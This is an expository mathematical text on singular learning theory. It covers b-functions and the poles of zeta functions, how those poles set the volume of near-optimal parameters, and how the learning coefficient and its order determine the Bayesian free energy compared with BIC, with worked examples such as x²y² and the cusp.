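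*Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2012) cites the b-function to guarantee that the zeta function of a Bayesian network continues to the complex plane. It then uses resolution to bound λ, since even a partial resolution can reveal a pole −μ, which shows that λ ≤ μ.

### Computing some b-functions

For f = x the operator is d/dx and b(s) = s + 1. For f = x², two derivatives are necessary:

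d²/dx² x^(2s+2) = (2s + 2)(2s + 1) x^(2s).

Dividing by 4 gives b(s) = (s + 1)(s + 1/2). One round of the continuation on the real line then reads

ζ(z) = 1/( 4(z + 1)(z + 1/2) ) · ∫ (x²)^(z+1) φ″(x) dx.

At z = −1/2 the integral is ∫|x| φ″(x) dx = 2φ(0), so ζ has a pole there with residue φ(0), provided the prior is not zero at the origin. At z = −1 the integral is ∫φ″(x) dx, which is 0 because φ′ vanishes at both ends, so the root −1 of b is not a pole of this ζ.

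A monomial factors into one such calculation per variable. Each x_j^(a_j) contributes the roots −1/a_j, −2/a_j, …, −1. For x²y⁴,

b(s) = (s + 1/4)(s + 1/2)²(s + 3/4)(s + 1)².

The largest root is −1/4, with multiplicity 1, which agrees with (λ, m) = (1/4, 1). The number −1/3, a spurious candidate from blowing up the origin, is neither a root of b nor a root minus a whole number.

The method also extends to weights that vanish on W₀. *Upper bounds for roots of b-functions, following Kashiwara and Lichtin* (Dirks and Mustață, 2020) studies the equation for g·f^s, where g is a second function. If f and g are monomials with exponents a_j and h_j, the possible roots are −(h_j + i)/a_j for i = 1, …, a_j. With K = a²b² and the weight |a||b|³, as for Jeffreys' prior in the tanh model, the possible roots are −1 and −3/2 from a, and −2 and −5/2 from b. The largest is −1, which agrees with the direct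 integral.

For the sum of squares f = x₁² + … + x_d², the right operator is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all the variables. The first derivative of f^(s+1) in x_j is 2(s + 1) x_j f^s, and the second is

2(s + 1) f^s + 4s(s + 1) x_j² f^(s−1).

Adding over j turns the squares x_j² into another factor f, and the total is

(2d(s + 1) + 4s(s + 1)) f^s = 4(s + 1)(s + d/2) f^s.

So b(s) = (s + 1)(s + d/2), and the root −d/2 is the pole that a regular model has.

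The cusp f = x² + y³ is already much harder to guess. Kollár gives

b(s) = (s + 1)(s + 5/6)(s + 7/6)

and an operator of third order. In full, the operator is

P = (1/27) ∂³/∂y³ + (y/6) ∂³/∂x²∂y + (x/8) ∂³/∂x³ + (3/8) ∂²/∂x².

The formula printed in *Singularities of Pairs* omits the last term, which the identity requires. For example, at s = 0, applying P to x² + y³ gives 6/27 + 6/8 = 35/36, which equals 1 · 5/6 · 7/6.

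The divergence in the cusp model was half the square of such a function, K = ½(y² − x³)². Exchanging the variables and changing a sign leaves b as it was. To get from f^(2s+2) down to f^(2s), use the functional equation twice, first with 2s + 1 and then with 2s in place of s. The product b(2s) b(2s + 1) therefore serves for f², and its roots are

−5/12, −1/2, −7/12, −11/12, −1, −13/12.

The largest candidate is −5/12, which took three blow-ups to find. The list from the resolution also contained −2/3 and −3/4. Neither is a root minus a whole number, so neither is a pole for any smooth prior that vanishes near the boundary. These poles could come only from the y and x² terms in the prior's Taylor series, which are proportional to the partial derivatives of y² − x³, so one more integration by parts removes them. The x term is not proportional to either partial derivative, and −7/12 is a pole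 whenever the prior has a nonzero slope in the x direction at the cusp.

Such explicit answers are rare. Walther writes that, apart from the functional equation, there is no known way to describe the roots of b. Algorithms for computing b exist, but for a realistic statistical model the b-function is more useful for proving that the continuation exists than for computing λ.

### Rational roots and the complex threshold

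If f vanishes somewhere, then s = −1 is always a root of b. At s = −1 the functional equation becomes P(−1)·1 = b(−1)/f. The left-hand side is a polynomial, while 1/f blows up where f = 0, so b(−1) must be 0. We have b(s) = s + 1 exactly when the set f = 0 has no singular points in complex space. The divergence K never satisfies this condition, because its gradient vanishes at every point of W₀.

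Masaki Kashiwara proved in 1976 that all roots of b are negative rational numbers, which implies that the poles are rational. His proof uses resolution of singularities, although the continuation itself does not need it. He compared b with the b-function of f after a resolution, where f is locally a monomial and the roots are clearly negative and rational.

In 1989 Ben Lichtin refined the comparison by showing that every root is one of the candidate poles from the resolution, −(h_j + 1 + i)/N_j, where N_j is the order to which f vanishes along a coordinate (2k_j in the case of K). Only finitely many of these candidates are roots, and in two or more variables the roots all lie between −d and 0. Kashiwara and Bernard Malgrange also related the roots to monodromy, which is how the complex level set f = t changes as t circles 0. This relation motivates the monodromy conjecture about p-adic zeta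 functions.

To say which number is the largest root, we have to move from real to complex variables. For a polynomial f on complex d-dimensional space, define

Z(s) = ∫ |f(x)|^(2s) φ(x) dx,

where φ is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region, and dx is the ordinary volume in 2d real dimensions. The complex log canonical threshold c of f is the largest bound on the exponents for which |f|^(−2c′) has a finite integral near every point when c′ < c. For f = x, polar coordinates in the complex plane give c = 1. Near any smooth point of f = 0 we can use f itself as a coordinate, so c is never more than 1.

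The theorem of Kollár and Lichtin states that the largest root of b is −c. Kollár's half of the proof shows that −c is a root. Take the complex conjugate of the functional equation and multiply it by the original. Derivatives in the complex variables treat the conjugate of f as a constant, so the two operators do not interfere. For real s, integration by parts then gives

b(s)² ∫ |f|^(2s) φ dx = ∫ |f|^(2s+2) φ₁ dx.

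If φ is non-negative, and positive at a point where the threshold is attained, then the integral on the left grows without bound as s decreases to −c, while the one on the right stays finite. So b(−c) must be 0.

The same equation does not immediately exclude a larger root t, because at such a root it would only require the right-hand integral to vanish for every φ. Kollár calls this "a rather rare accident", but says that one cannot rule it out without knowing something about P. Lichtin's list excludes a larger root, because the largest number on it is −min (h_j + 1)/N_j, which equals −c.

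For the zeta function of learning the integral is over real parameters, and there the theorem fails. Letting z decrease to −λ in the real formula shows that −λ is still a root of b, as Saito proved in his 2007 paper on real thresholds, but it need not be the largest. The multiplicity can also differ from the order of the pole:

| K | b(s), or a multiple of it | Largest root of b (multiplicity) | Largest pole of ζ (order) |
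|---|---|---|---|
| x² | (s + 1/2)(s + 1) | −1/2 (1) | −1/2 (1) |
| x²y² | (s + 1/2)²(s + 1)² | −1/2 (2) | −1/2 (2) |
| (y² − x³)² | b(2s) b(2s + 1), with b for the cusp | −5/12 (1) | −5/12 (1) |
| x₁² + x₂² | (s + 1)² | −1 (2) | −1 (1) |
| x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | (s + 1)(s + 3/2) | −1 (1) | −3/2 (1) |

In the last two rows, one factor of z + 1 cancels because the numerator at z = −1 is the integral of the Laplacian of φ, which is 0 for a φ that vanishes near the boundary. A regular model with three parameters therefore has λ = 3/2, although the complex threshold of its K is 1.

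### Which roots are poles?

Every pole equals a root of b minus a whole number, but the argument does not show that every root is a pole. The known results on this question again concern the complex integral Z(s), where a number counts as a pole if it is a pole for at least one φ. With this definition, if β is a pole then so is β − 1, because multiplying φ by |f|² has the same effect as raising s by one, which moves the pole one unit left. So for each root, it is enough to know the smallest whole number that gives a pole when subtracted from it.

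Daniel Barlet proved in 1984 that if s₀ is a root, then s₀ − m is a pole for some m = 0, 1, 2, … In 1985 François Loeser asked whether every root is itself a pole. According to *Bernstein-Sato polynomials in commutative algebra*, he proved that the poles are exactly the roots and their shifts in two cases. The first is plane curves without repeated components. The second is isolated singularities whose variables can be weighted so that every term of f has the same total weight. The cusp belongs to both, with weights 1/2 for x and 1/3 for y. Its three roots, −5/6, −1 and −7/6, are all poles of Z.

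Smooth points of f = 0 produce poles at −1, −2, −3, …, just as f = x does, and these poles carry no information about the singularity. Davis, Lőrincz and Yang (2024), in *Archimedean zeta functions, singularities, and Hodge theory*, remove them by dividing Z(s) by Γ(s + 1), which has a pole of order 1 at each of these numbers and is never zero. The corresponding step for the b-function is to divide b(s) by s + 1. The minimal exponent of f is minus the largest root of the quotient. It refines the complex threshold, which is the smaller of the minimal exponent and 1. For the cusp, both equal 5/6. For a sum of d squares, the minimal exponent is d/2, while the threshold is 1 for every d ≥ 2.

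Davis and colleagues prove that minus the minimal exponent is the largest pole of Z(s)/Γ(s + 1), and that the order of this pole equals its multiplicity as a root of b(s)/(s + 1). For a sum of four squares, b(s)/(s + 1) = s + 2, so Z(s)/Γ(s + 1) has a pole of order 1 at −2. Z(s) itself has a pole of order 2 there, because the trivial pole from Γ(s + 1) adds one. Loeser had already shown that minus the minimal exponent is a pole when the singularity is isolated, but the result on its order is new even in that case.

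When the minimal exponent is below 1, the proof is easy because the exponent equals the threshold, and positivity prevents cancellation, as it did at the largest pole of ζ. When it is above 1, the integral diverges before s reaches the pole, and its continuation has no obvious sign. Davis and colleagues instead use a result from Hodge theory, which attaches extra algebraic structure to the complex level sets of f. The leading coefficient at the pole comes from a Hermitian form, and they show that this form is either positive or negative definite on the relevant part of that structure.

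The theorem can also yield the minimal exponent without b. The Whitney umbrella is the surface x₁² = x₂²x₃, which crosses itself along a line. One blow-up along the x₃ axis puts x₁ = x₂u, so that

f = x₂²(u² − x₃),

with Jacobian x₂. In the complex integral, the factors in x₂ amount to |x₂|^(4s+2), which gives a pole at s = −1. The factor u² − x₃ can serve as a coordinate and gives another pole at s = −1. The two surfaces x₂ = 0 and u² = x₃ meet, so Z has a pole of order 2. Dividing by Γ(s + 1) leaves order 1, and the minimal exponent is 1.

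Loeser's question has a negative answer for roots in general. The counterexample grew out of a question about operators. At s = −α the functional equation reads

P(−α) f^(1−α) = b(−α) f^(−α).

If −α is not a root, we can divide by b(−α) and recover f^(−α) from the less singular power f^(1−α). If it is a root, the right-hand side is 0, so P no longer recovers f^(−α). Nero Budur and Uli Walther asked whether all other operators must then fail too. Saito (2015), in *D-modules generated by rational powers of holomorphic functions*, showed that they must under several conditions, for instance when the singularity is isolated and the monodromy is diagonalizable. But he also constructed a function of three variables, with an isolated singularity, for which −13/30 is a root and another operator turns f^(17/30) into f^(−13/30).

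Davis and colleagues prove that if such an operator exists for a root of multiplicity 1 between −1 and 0, then the root is not a pole. Saito's function satisfies these conditions, so −13/30 is a root of its b-function but not a pole of Z for any φ. To their knowledge, this is the first such example. By Barlet's theorem, −13/30 − m is a pole for some m ≥ 1. The largest root of b is always a pole of Z, so Saito's function must have a root larger than −13/30, and its complex threshold is less than 13/30.

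## How do the poles determine the volume of near-optimal parameters?

The integral of K^z diverges at z = −λ because too much of the prior lies where K is close to zero. The near-optimal volume measures how much. It is the prior mass of the parameters whose divergence is less than t:

V(t) = ∫ φ(w) dw, over the parameters with K(w) < t.

As t grows, V(t) rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 once t exceeds the largest value of K. For small t, the poles of ζ determine how V(t) behaves.

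### Sorting parameters by their divergence

The derivative of V is the state density v(t). The parameters with K between t and t + dt form a thin shell around W₀, and v(t) dt is the prior mass of that shell. A common shorthand is

v(t) = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw,

where δ is the Dirac delta, which puts all its weight at 0. Takahashi and Aoyagi (2014), in *Analysis of singularities in learning theory by Schwartz distribution*, turn this shorthand into a definition. Near a point where the gradient of K is not zero, K can replace one of the coordinates, say w_j. Set K equal to t and integrate φ/|∂K/∂w_j| over the other coordinates. The division is there because the shell is thin where K is steep. The gradient does vanish on W₀ itself, but since K is analytic on a compact region, it vanishes nowhere else on the level sets with t small enough.

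For K = w² with a uniform prior on [0, 1], the condition K < t means w < √t. So for 0 < t < 1, the volume is V(t) = √t and the density is v(t) = 1/(2√t). The density goes to infinity as t goes to 0, even though the volume goes to 0.

We can now compute ζ(z) shell by shell. On the shell at t, the integrand K^z is t^z, so

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,

with t running from 0 to the largest value of K. An integral over d parameters has become an integral over one variable, the Mellin transform of v. (Many textbooks write t^(z−1) instead of t^z, which moves all the poles by one.) In the example, the integral of t^z/(2√t) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2z + 1), as before.

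### From powers of t to poles

If v(t) = t^(λ−1) on (0, 1), its transform is the integral of t^(z+λ−1), which is 1/(z + λ). Differentiate both sides m − 1 times with respect to z. On the left, each derivative produces a factor log t. On the right, the derivatives produce (−1)^(m−1) (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m. After dividing by the constants, we get

∫₀¹ t^z · t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1)/(m−1)! dt = 1/(z + λ)^m.

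So the power of t in v gives the position of the pole, and the power of the logarithm gives its order. For K = x²y² on the unit square, the zeta function is

1/(2z + 1)² = (1/4) · 1/(z + 1/2)².

Reading the formula from right to left, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, gives

v(t) = log(1/t)/(4√t) for 0 < t < 1.

This works at once because ζ has only one pole and no other terms. Most zeta functions have infinitely many poles, and to recover v from them we need the inverse of the Mellin transform:

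v(t) = (1/2πi) ∫ ζ(z) t^(−z−1) dz.

The integral runs upward along the vertical line Re z = c, where c > −λ. Takahashi and Aoyagi require that t^c v(t) have a finite integral and that v not oscillate too much near t. If v jumps at t, the formula gives the midpoint of the jump.

### Moving the contour

On the line Re z = c, the absolute value of t^(−z−1) is t^(−c−1). When t is small, this factor shrinks as the line moves left. So we move the line past −λ to Re z = −λ − δ, with δ small enough that we cross no other poles. By the residue theorem, v(t) is the residue at −λ plus the integral along the new line.

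To find the residue, write

t^(−z−1) = t^(λ−1) exp((z + λ) log(1/t)).

Multiply by A/(z + λ)^m, the leading term of ζ near −λ, and expand the exponential. The coefficient of 1/(z + λ) is

A t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1)/(m − 1)!,

in agreement with the formula above. Terms of ζ with a lower power of 1/(z + λ) give the same power of t with fewer logarithms. The integral along the new line is at most a constant times t^(λ+δ−1), which is smaller than the residue, but only if |ζ| has a finite integral along that line. The residue theorem also needs ζ to go to zero on the horizontal segments that join the two lines far above and below the real axis.

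An example shows what can go wrong without this decay. Suppose K took only the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, with prior mass 2^(−k) at the value 2^(−k). Then

ζ(z) = Σ 2^(−k(z+1)) = 1/(2^(z+1) − 1).

The only real pole is at −1, with order 1 and A = 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. V(t)/t oscillates however small t is, equalling 1 at each t = 2^(−k) and jumping to 2 just above it, whereas the residue at −1 alone would give V(t) ≈ 1.44t. The oscillation comes from infinitely many other poles with real part −1. These poles exist because ζ is periodic in the imaginary direction, which also means that it does not decay in that direction.

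An analytic K rules out these extra poles, because all its poles are real. It remains to prove that ζ decays, and normal crossing form makes this easy. In a chart, K is a positive factor a(u) times a monomial. If the monomial contains u₁^(2k₁), we can use u₁ · a^(1/(2k₁)) as the first coordinate instead of u₁, and then K is exactly a monomial. The weight ψ no longer depends on z. In one coordinate, integration by parts gives

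∫ u^(2kz+h) ψ(u) du = −1/(2kz + h + 1) · ∫ u^(2kz+h+1) ψ′(u) du,

where u runs over the positive numbers and ψ is zero beyond the edge of the chart. Each repetition divides by another factor that grows in proportion to |z|, while the remaining integral stays bounded on a vertical line. So the contribution of the chart falls faster than any power of 1/|z| along the line. With several coordinates, we integrate by parts in each coordinate on which K depends.

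The charts cover only a neighborhood of W₀. Elsewhere K is at least some ε > 0, so those parameters have no effect on v(t) for t < ε, and we can leave them out before inverting. Leaving them out helps because the full zeta function may decay slowly. For K = w² on [0, 1] it is 1/(2z + 1), whose absolute value has an infinite integral along every vertical line. The slow decay comes from the jump in v at t = 1, where the parameter region ends, and this jump doesn't affect v(t) for small t.

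Number theorists have the same problem when they count objects of bounded size, but they can use much weaker assumptions. *Igusa integrals and volume asymptotics in analytic and adelic geometry* (2009) allows the zeta function to grow along the line, but no faster than some power of |z|. Its theorem concerns the integral of f^(−s) and the mass of the set f ≤ B for large B, which covers V(t) if we take f = 1/K and B = 1/t.

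*Conductor zeta function for the GL(2) universal family* (2021) allows for such growth by replacing the sharp cutoff with a smooth one, whose Mellin transform decays fast enough to compensate. The true count can only increase with the cutoff, so smoothed counts with slightly different cutoffs bound it above and below. Making the smooth cutoff sharper brings these bounds closer together but increases the error from the contour, so the proof uses the sharpness that balances the two. The volume V(t) also increases with t, so the same argument applies.

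### The leading term

Integrating v from 0 to t divides the leading term by λ and raises the power of t by one. If ζ(z) behaves like A/(z + λ)^m near −λ, then as t goes to 0,

V(t) behaves like A t^λ (−log t)^(m−1) / (λ (m−1)!),

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides goes to 1. The constant A is positive, because no cancellation can happen at the largest pole. *Tamagawa numbers of polarized algebraic varieties* has a constant of the same form in a theorem for counting the rational points of an algebraic variety, with a growth rate in place of λ.

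For x²y², we can check this by computing an area. The condition x²y² < t means xy < √t. If x < √t, every y in [0, 1] qualifies. Otherwise, y must be less than √t/x. So

V(t) = √t + ∫ (√t/x) dx = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)),

where x runs from √t to 1. Differentiating gives log(1/t)/(4√t), the density found above. The general formula, with A = 1/4, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, gives ½√t log(1/t), which is the larger of the two terms in V(t).

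At t = 10⁻⁴, the exact volume is 0.056 and the leading term is 0.046. The leading term comes within 1% of the exact volume only when t is below about 10⁻⁸⁶. When the pole's order m is greater than 1, the corrections from the same pole are smaller than the leading term only by factors of log(1/t), so they remain noticeable at any realistic t.

For K = x² + y² on the same square, the near-optimal set is a quarter of a disc of radius √t when t ≤ 1. Its volume is V(t) = πt/4, with λ = 1, m = 1 and no logarithmic factor. At t = 10⁻⁴ the volume is 0.000079, about 1/700 of the volume for K = x²y².

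The logarithm comes from the two arms of the near-optimal set along the axes. The set xy < √t contains a square of side t^(1/4) at the origin, whose area is √t. Beyond the square, an arm runs along each axis, with thickness proportional to 1/x or 1/y. Each time x doubles, the arm is half as thick but the next stretch is twice as long, so each doubling adds area √t log 2. The number of doublings between t^(1/4) and 1 is proportional to log(1/t). David Kewei Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, found the same pattern for the integral of exp(−Nxy) over a square, where the arms contribute the leading term, N⁻¹ log N, and the part near the origin contributes only a multiple of N⁻¹.

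### Why the parameter region must be compact

The arms also show what can happen on an unbounded region. On a square of side b, with weight 1, the area is

√t (1 + ½ log(b⁴/t)).

For any fixed b, the leading term as t goes to 0 is still ½√t log(1/t). But if b goes to infinity first, the area V(t) is infinite for every t > 0. David Lin came across this problem when he tried to compute v for xy on the whole quadrant, following a statement of the theorem that omitted the compactness assumption. In Takahashi and Aoyagi's exact formula for v, which covers any monomial whose coordinates all have the same ratio λ, the size of the box also enters only through the logarithm. The problem does not arise for x² + y², because the near-optimal set is a small disc whatever the size of the region.

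A prior that integrates to one keeps V(t) finite, but V(t) may still depend on the prior's tail. For example, the function K(w) = 1/(1 + w²) on the real line is never zero, but it is smaller than t when |w| is larger than about 1/√t. With the Cauchy prior, whose density falls off like 1/w², V(t) is about (2/π)√t. With a normal prior, V(t) falls faster than any power of t. K is the same in both cases, so an exponent found this way depends on the prior as well as the model. Watanabe excludes such cases by requiring the prior to be zero outside a compact set.

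### The learning coefficient as a scaling exponent

In a regular model with d parameters, the set K < t is approximately an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2). In general, V(t) is roughly t^λ, so 2λ takes the place of the dimension. For example, the tanh network with two hidden units has four parameters, λ = 2/3 and m = 1 when the true mean is 0. If we demand a better fit by making t a thousand times smaller, the prior mass V(t) becomes about 100 times smaller. In a regular model with four parameters, it would become a million times smaller.

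This also gives a simple upper bound on λ. Suppose that W₀ contains a smooth piece of dimension r in the interior of W, and that the prior is positive there. Both K and its gradient vanish on W₀, so near this piece K is at most a constant C times the squared distance to it. Every parameter within a distance of √(t/C) then has K < t. These parameters form a tube around the piece, with a volume proportional to t^((d−r)/2). V(t) cannot shrink faster than the tube, so

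λ ≤ (d − r)/2.

Lin (2013), in *Singular Learning Theory Part II*, credits this bound to Watanabe. For K = x²y², the bound equals the true value of λ, 1/2. For the cusp, K = (y² − x³)², the bound is also 1/2, but λ is only 5/12, because the near-optimal set widens at the sharp point and the tube does not cover the wider part.

We can recover λ by comparing the volume at two levels. Fix a positive number a other than 1. In the ratio V(at)/V(t), the constant cancels, the ratio of the logarithms goes to 1, and the limit is a^λ. Therefore

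λ = lim log( V(at)/V(t) ) / log a, as t → 0.

The simpler quotient log V(t)/log t has the same limit but does not cancel the constant factor in V(t). The table compares the two quotients on the unit square, with a = 1/2.

| K | t | V(t) | log V(t)/log t | From V(t/2)/V(t) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.402 | 0.467 | 1/2 |
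| x² + y² | 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.026 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y² | 10⁻¹² | 7.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.009 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is exact for x² + y² and clearly better for x²y², though there it is still 7% too low at t = 10⁻¹² because the logarithm makes V(t) shrink a little more slowly than t^λ. Once we have λ, we can find the multiplicity m from V(t)/t^λ, which grows like (log(1/t))^(m − 1).

### What the smaller poles add

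As we move the contour further left, it passes the other poles one by one. A pole of order p at −μ adds to V(t) a term equal to t^μ times a polynomial of degree p − 1 in log t. Takahashi and Aoyagi write out the corresponding expansion of v over all the poles, and Lin also computes its coefficients from those of ζ. Since μ is greater than λ, these terms are smaller than the leading one by a power of t.

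The function x²y⁴ on the unit square has the zeta function 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). Splitting it into partial fractions and inverting each one gives

V(t) = 2t^(1/4) − √t.

The second term is negative because y stops at 1. At a given y, the values of x that qualify form an interval whose length is the smaller of √t/y² and 1. If y could run to infinity, the total area would be exactly 2t^(1/4). The second term subtracts the part with y > 1, which has area √t.

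The cusp can be handled similarly, by substituting x = t^(1/6)X and y = t^(1/4)Y. The condition (y² − x³)² < t becomes |Y² − X³| < 1, and areas scale by a factor of t^(1/6+1/4) = t^(5/12). The region |Y² − X³| < 1 extends to infinity along the curve, but its width shrinks like X^(−3/2), so its area is finite. V(t) is therefore a constant times t^(5/12) to leading order, with no logarithm. A similar substitution for x²y² gives the region |XY| < 1, whose area is infinite, so a logarithm appears there. For the cusp, cutting the region off at the edge of the unit disc removes an area proportional to t^(1/2), which is the contribution of the next pole, at −1/2.

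When K is a sum of pure powers, we can find the volume by rescaling each coordinate by its own power of t. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) uses such a rescaling to show that a near-optimal volume is proportional to t^λ. For x⁴ + y⁴ on the unit square, both coordinates scale like t^(1/4), so V(t) is about 0.93√t. The function x²y² has the same λ, but its volume is larger by a factor that grows like log(1/t) as t → 0.

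The poles determine the expansion of V(t). Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, answers the converse question of whether the expansion determines the poles, for a holomorphic function f of several complex variables. Here V(ε) is the volume of the set |f| < ε in a small ball. The exponents in its expansion are poles of the integral of |f|^(−2s), and the smallest of these is the complex log canonical threshold. Grulha's procedure finds the leading exponent from log V(ε)/log ε, then the power of the logarithm and the coefficient. It then subtracts that term and repeats the process on the remainder.

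Grulha's expansion includes only the term with the highest power of the logarithm at each pole. This is enough if the pole has order 1. At a pole of higher order, lower powers of the logarithm usually appear too, as in the volume √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)) for x²y². Subtracting only ½√t log(1/t) leaves √t, so the procedure gives the exponent 1/2 again instead of the exponent from the next pole. Subtracting all the terms with the same power of t together before continuing avoids this.

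Even with the correct expansion, neighboring poles can be almost impossible to separate numerically. For f = x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, Grulha finds the exponents 5/12 and 3/7, so the first two terms of V(ε) are multiples of ε^(5/6) and ε^(6/7). The ratio of the second power to the first is ε^(1/42), which doesn't fall to 1/10 until ε = 10⁻⁴². The resolution also gives the candidate exponent 4/7, but Grulha leaves open whether the contributions from different charts cancel at that value.

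Grulha's exponents are complex thresholds, and he says that they are not the real ones of learning theory. The idea of subtracting one group of terms after another also applies to the real V(t), but the exponents and logarithms can differ. For example, over the real numbers, x² + y² vanishes only at the origin, and the area where it is less than t is πt. Over the complex numbers, it factors as (x + iy)(x − iy), so it vanishes on two crossing lines, like xy. The volume where |x² + y²| < ε behaves like a constant times ε² log(1/ε), while the real volume has no logarithm.

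## How do the largest pole and its order set the free energy and the generalization error?

Without sampling noise, the marginal likelihood of n data points, relative to their likelihood under the truth, would be

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. So Z(n) is comparable to V(1/n), the prior mass of the parameters with K < 1/n, and λ and m determine how fast this mass shrinks as n grows.

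### The Laplace transform of the state density

We can compute Z(n) shell by shell, as we did for ζ(z). On the shell K = t, the integrand is e^(−nt), so

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

This integral is the Laplace transform of the state density v. Inverting the Mellin transform showed that, for small t, v(t) is approximately A t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1)/(m−1)!, where A/(z + λ)^m is the leading term of ζ near −λ. Shells with K above a fixed ε > 0 contribute at most e^(−nε), so only small t matters. Substituting t = s/n gives

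Z(n) ≈ A n^(−λ)/(m−1)! · ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds,

with s running from 0 to infinity. Because of the factor e^(−s), nearly all of the integral comes from moderate values of s, for which log s is small compared with log n. We can therefore replace the last factor by (log n)^(m−1). What remains is the gamma function Γ(λ), and

Z(n) ≈ A Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!.

Taking logarithms,

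−log Z(n) = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a constant + a term that goes to 0.

For K = x²y² on the unit square, v(t) = log(1/t)/(4√t), and we can keep the log s term. The integral of s^(−1/2) e^(−s) log s is Γ′(1/2) = −√π(γ + 2 log 2), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. So

Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96),

with an error that is exponentially small in n. For K = x² + y², the integral splits into two Gaussian integrals and Z(n) ≈ π/(4n). The table compares both with x⁴ + y⁴, which has the same λ as x²y² but m = 1.

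| K on the unit square | (λ, m) | Z(n) | Z(10,000) | −log Z(10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | (1, 1) | π/(4n) | 0.000079 | 9.45 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | (1/2, 1) | 0.82/√n | 0.0082 | 4.80 |
| x²y² | (1/2, 2) | (√π/4)(log n + 1.96)/√n | 0.0495 | 3.01 |

At n = 10,000, Z is about 630 times larger for x²y² than for x² + y². Most of the difference comes from λ, but the logarithm matters too, since Z is 6 times larger for x²y² than for x⁴ + y⁴, which has the same λ. Without the constant 1.96, the formula for x²y² would give 0.041, 18% too low.

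Lin (2012), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Singular Learning Theory*, expands a closely related integral, that of (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) over the unit square. Apart from a factor 2^(−N), this is the marginal likelihood of N coin tosses, exactly half of them heads, when the probability of heads is (1 + xy)/2 and the prior is uniform. With n = N/2, it has the same two leading terms as Z(n). (Lin's slides print 1/log 2 in the second term where the calculation gives log 2.)

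### From the integral to real data

Real data rarely split so evenly. Let w₀ be an optimal parameter, let f(x, w) = log( p(x|w₀)/p(x|w) ) as before, and let Kₙ(w) be the average of f(Xᵢ, w) over the data. The free energy then splits exactly into two parts:

F = −Σ log p(Xᵢ|w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The first part would be the whole free energy if we knew w₀ in advance. The second part is added because we have to learn w₀, and it is −log Z(n) with K replaced by Kₙ.

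Watanabe's theorem states that

F = −Σ log p(Xᵢ|w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Rₙ,

where the distribution of the random term Rₙ converges to a fixed distribution as n grows. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* states it under the standing assumptions on W, the prior and f, including the bound on the average of f². The power s of f that must have a finite average under the truth is at least 6 here, and all optimal parameters must give the same density. If the truth is in the model, s ≥ 4 is enough in the 2006 version by Watanabe, which adds that the mean of Rₙ converges too.

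Sampling noise does not change λ or m because it is small where K is small. By the condition on f², the fluctuations of f are at most proportional to √K, so an average over n data points differs from K by about √(K/n). On the shell where nK = s, we therefore have nKₙ = s − √s ξₙ, where ξₙ is a random function whose size does not grow with n. The noise multiplies the integrand e^(−s) by exp(√s ξₙ), and the integral over s still converges. This turns the constant AΓ(λ) into a random positive number but leaves the factor n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) unchanged. On W₀, ξₙ has the form 0/0, so the proof needs resolution of singularities to define it there. Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that once K is a monomial with even exponents, f is divisible by the square root of that monomial. The quotient is analytic, and ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process,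 a random function whose values are jointly normal.

For a normal distribution with variance 1, true mean 0 and a uniform prior for the mean on [−1, 1], we can calculate the random term. Let g be √n times the sample mean, which has a standard normal distribution. Then nKₙ(w) = nw²/2 − √n g w, and completing the square gives

F = −Σ log p(Xᵢ|0) + ½ log n − g²/2 − 0.23,

up to an error that goes to 0. A different sample changes g but not the coefficient ½. The term −g²/2 lowers the average free energy by ½. In general, averaging over samples can never make the second part of F larger than −log Z(n), because the logarithm of an integral of exponentials is a convex function of the exponent.

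### Comparison with the Bayesian information criterion

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the theorem gives the familiar penalty (d/2) log n. Gideon Schwarz's criterion of 1978 is

BIC = −Σ log p(Xᵢ|ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the maximum likelihood parameter, the one that gives the data the highest probability.

The formula also holds if there are several isolated, regular optimal parameters. Zwiernik shows that if the optimal parameters instead form a sufficiently regular smooth set of dimension r, then λ equals its upper bound (d − r)/2.

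The tanh network with one hidden unit and true mean 0 has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 10,000, the BIC penalty for its two parameters is log n ≈ 9.2, while the penalty given by λ and m is ½ log n − log log n ≈ 2.4. If we ignore bounded terms, BIC underestimates the network's marginal likelihood by a factor of about 900, which would bias a comparison with a regular model against the network.

The error can also depend on which distribution in the model is the true one. Lin considers a 3 × 3 table of data on 132 patients with schizophrenia. In the model, each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, and the two observed variables are independent within each class. The model has nine free parameters, so its BIC coefficient is 9/2. Lin finds λ = 5/2 if the observed variables are independent in the whole population, and λ = 7/2 for most other distributions in the model. λ rises to 4 or 9/2 only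 for certain patterns of zeros in the table. With n = 132, the penalty would be 12.2 under independence, compared with 22.0 for BIC. Because we do not know the true distribution, we have to estimate λ from the data.

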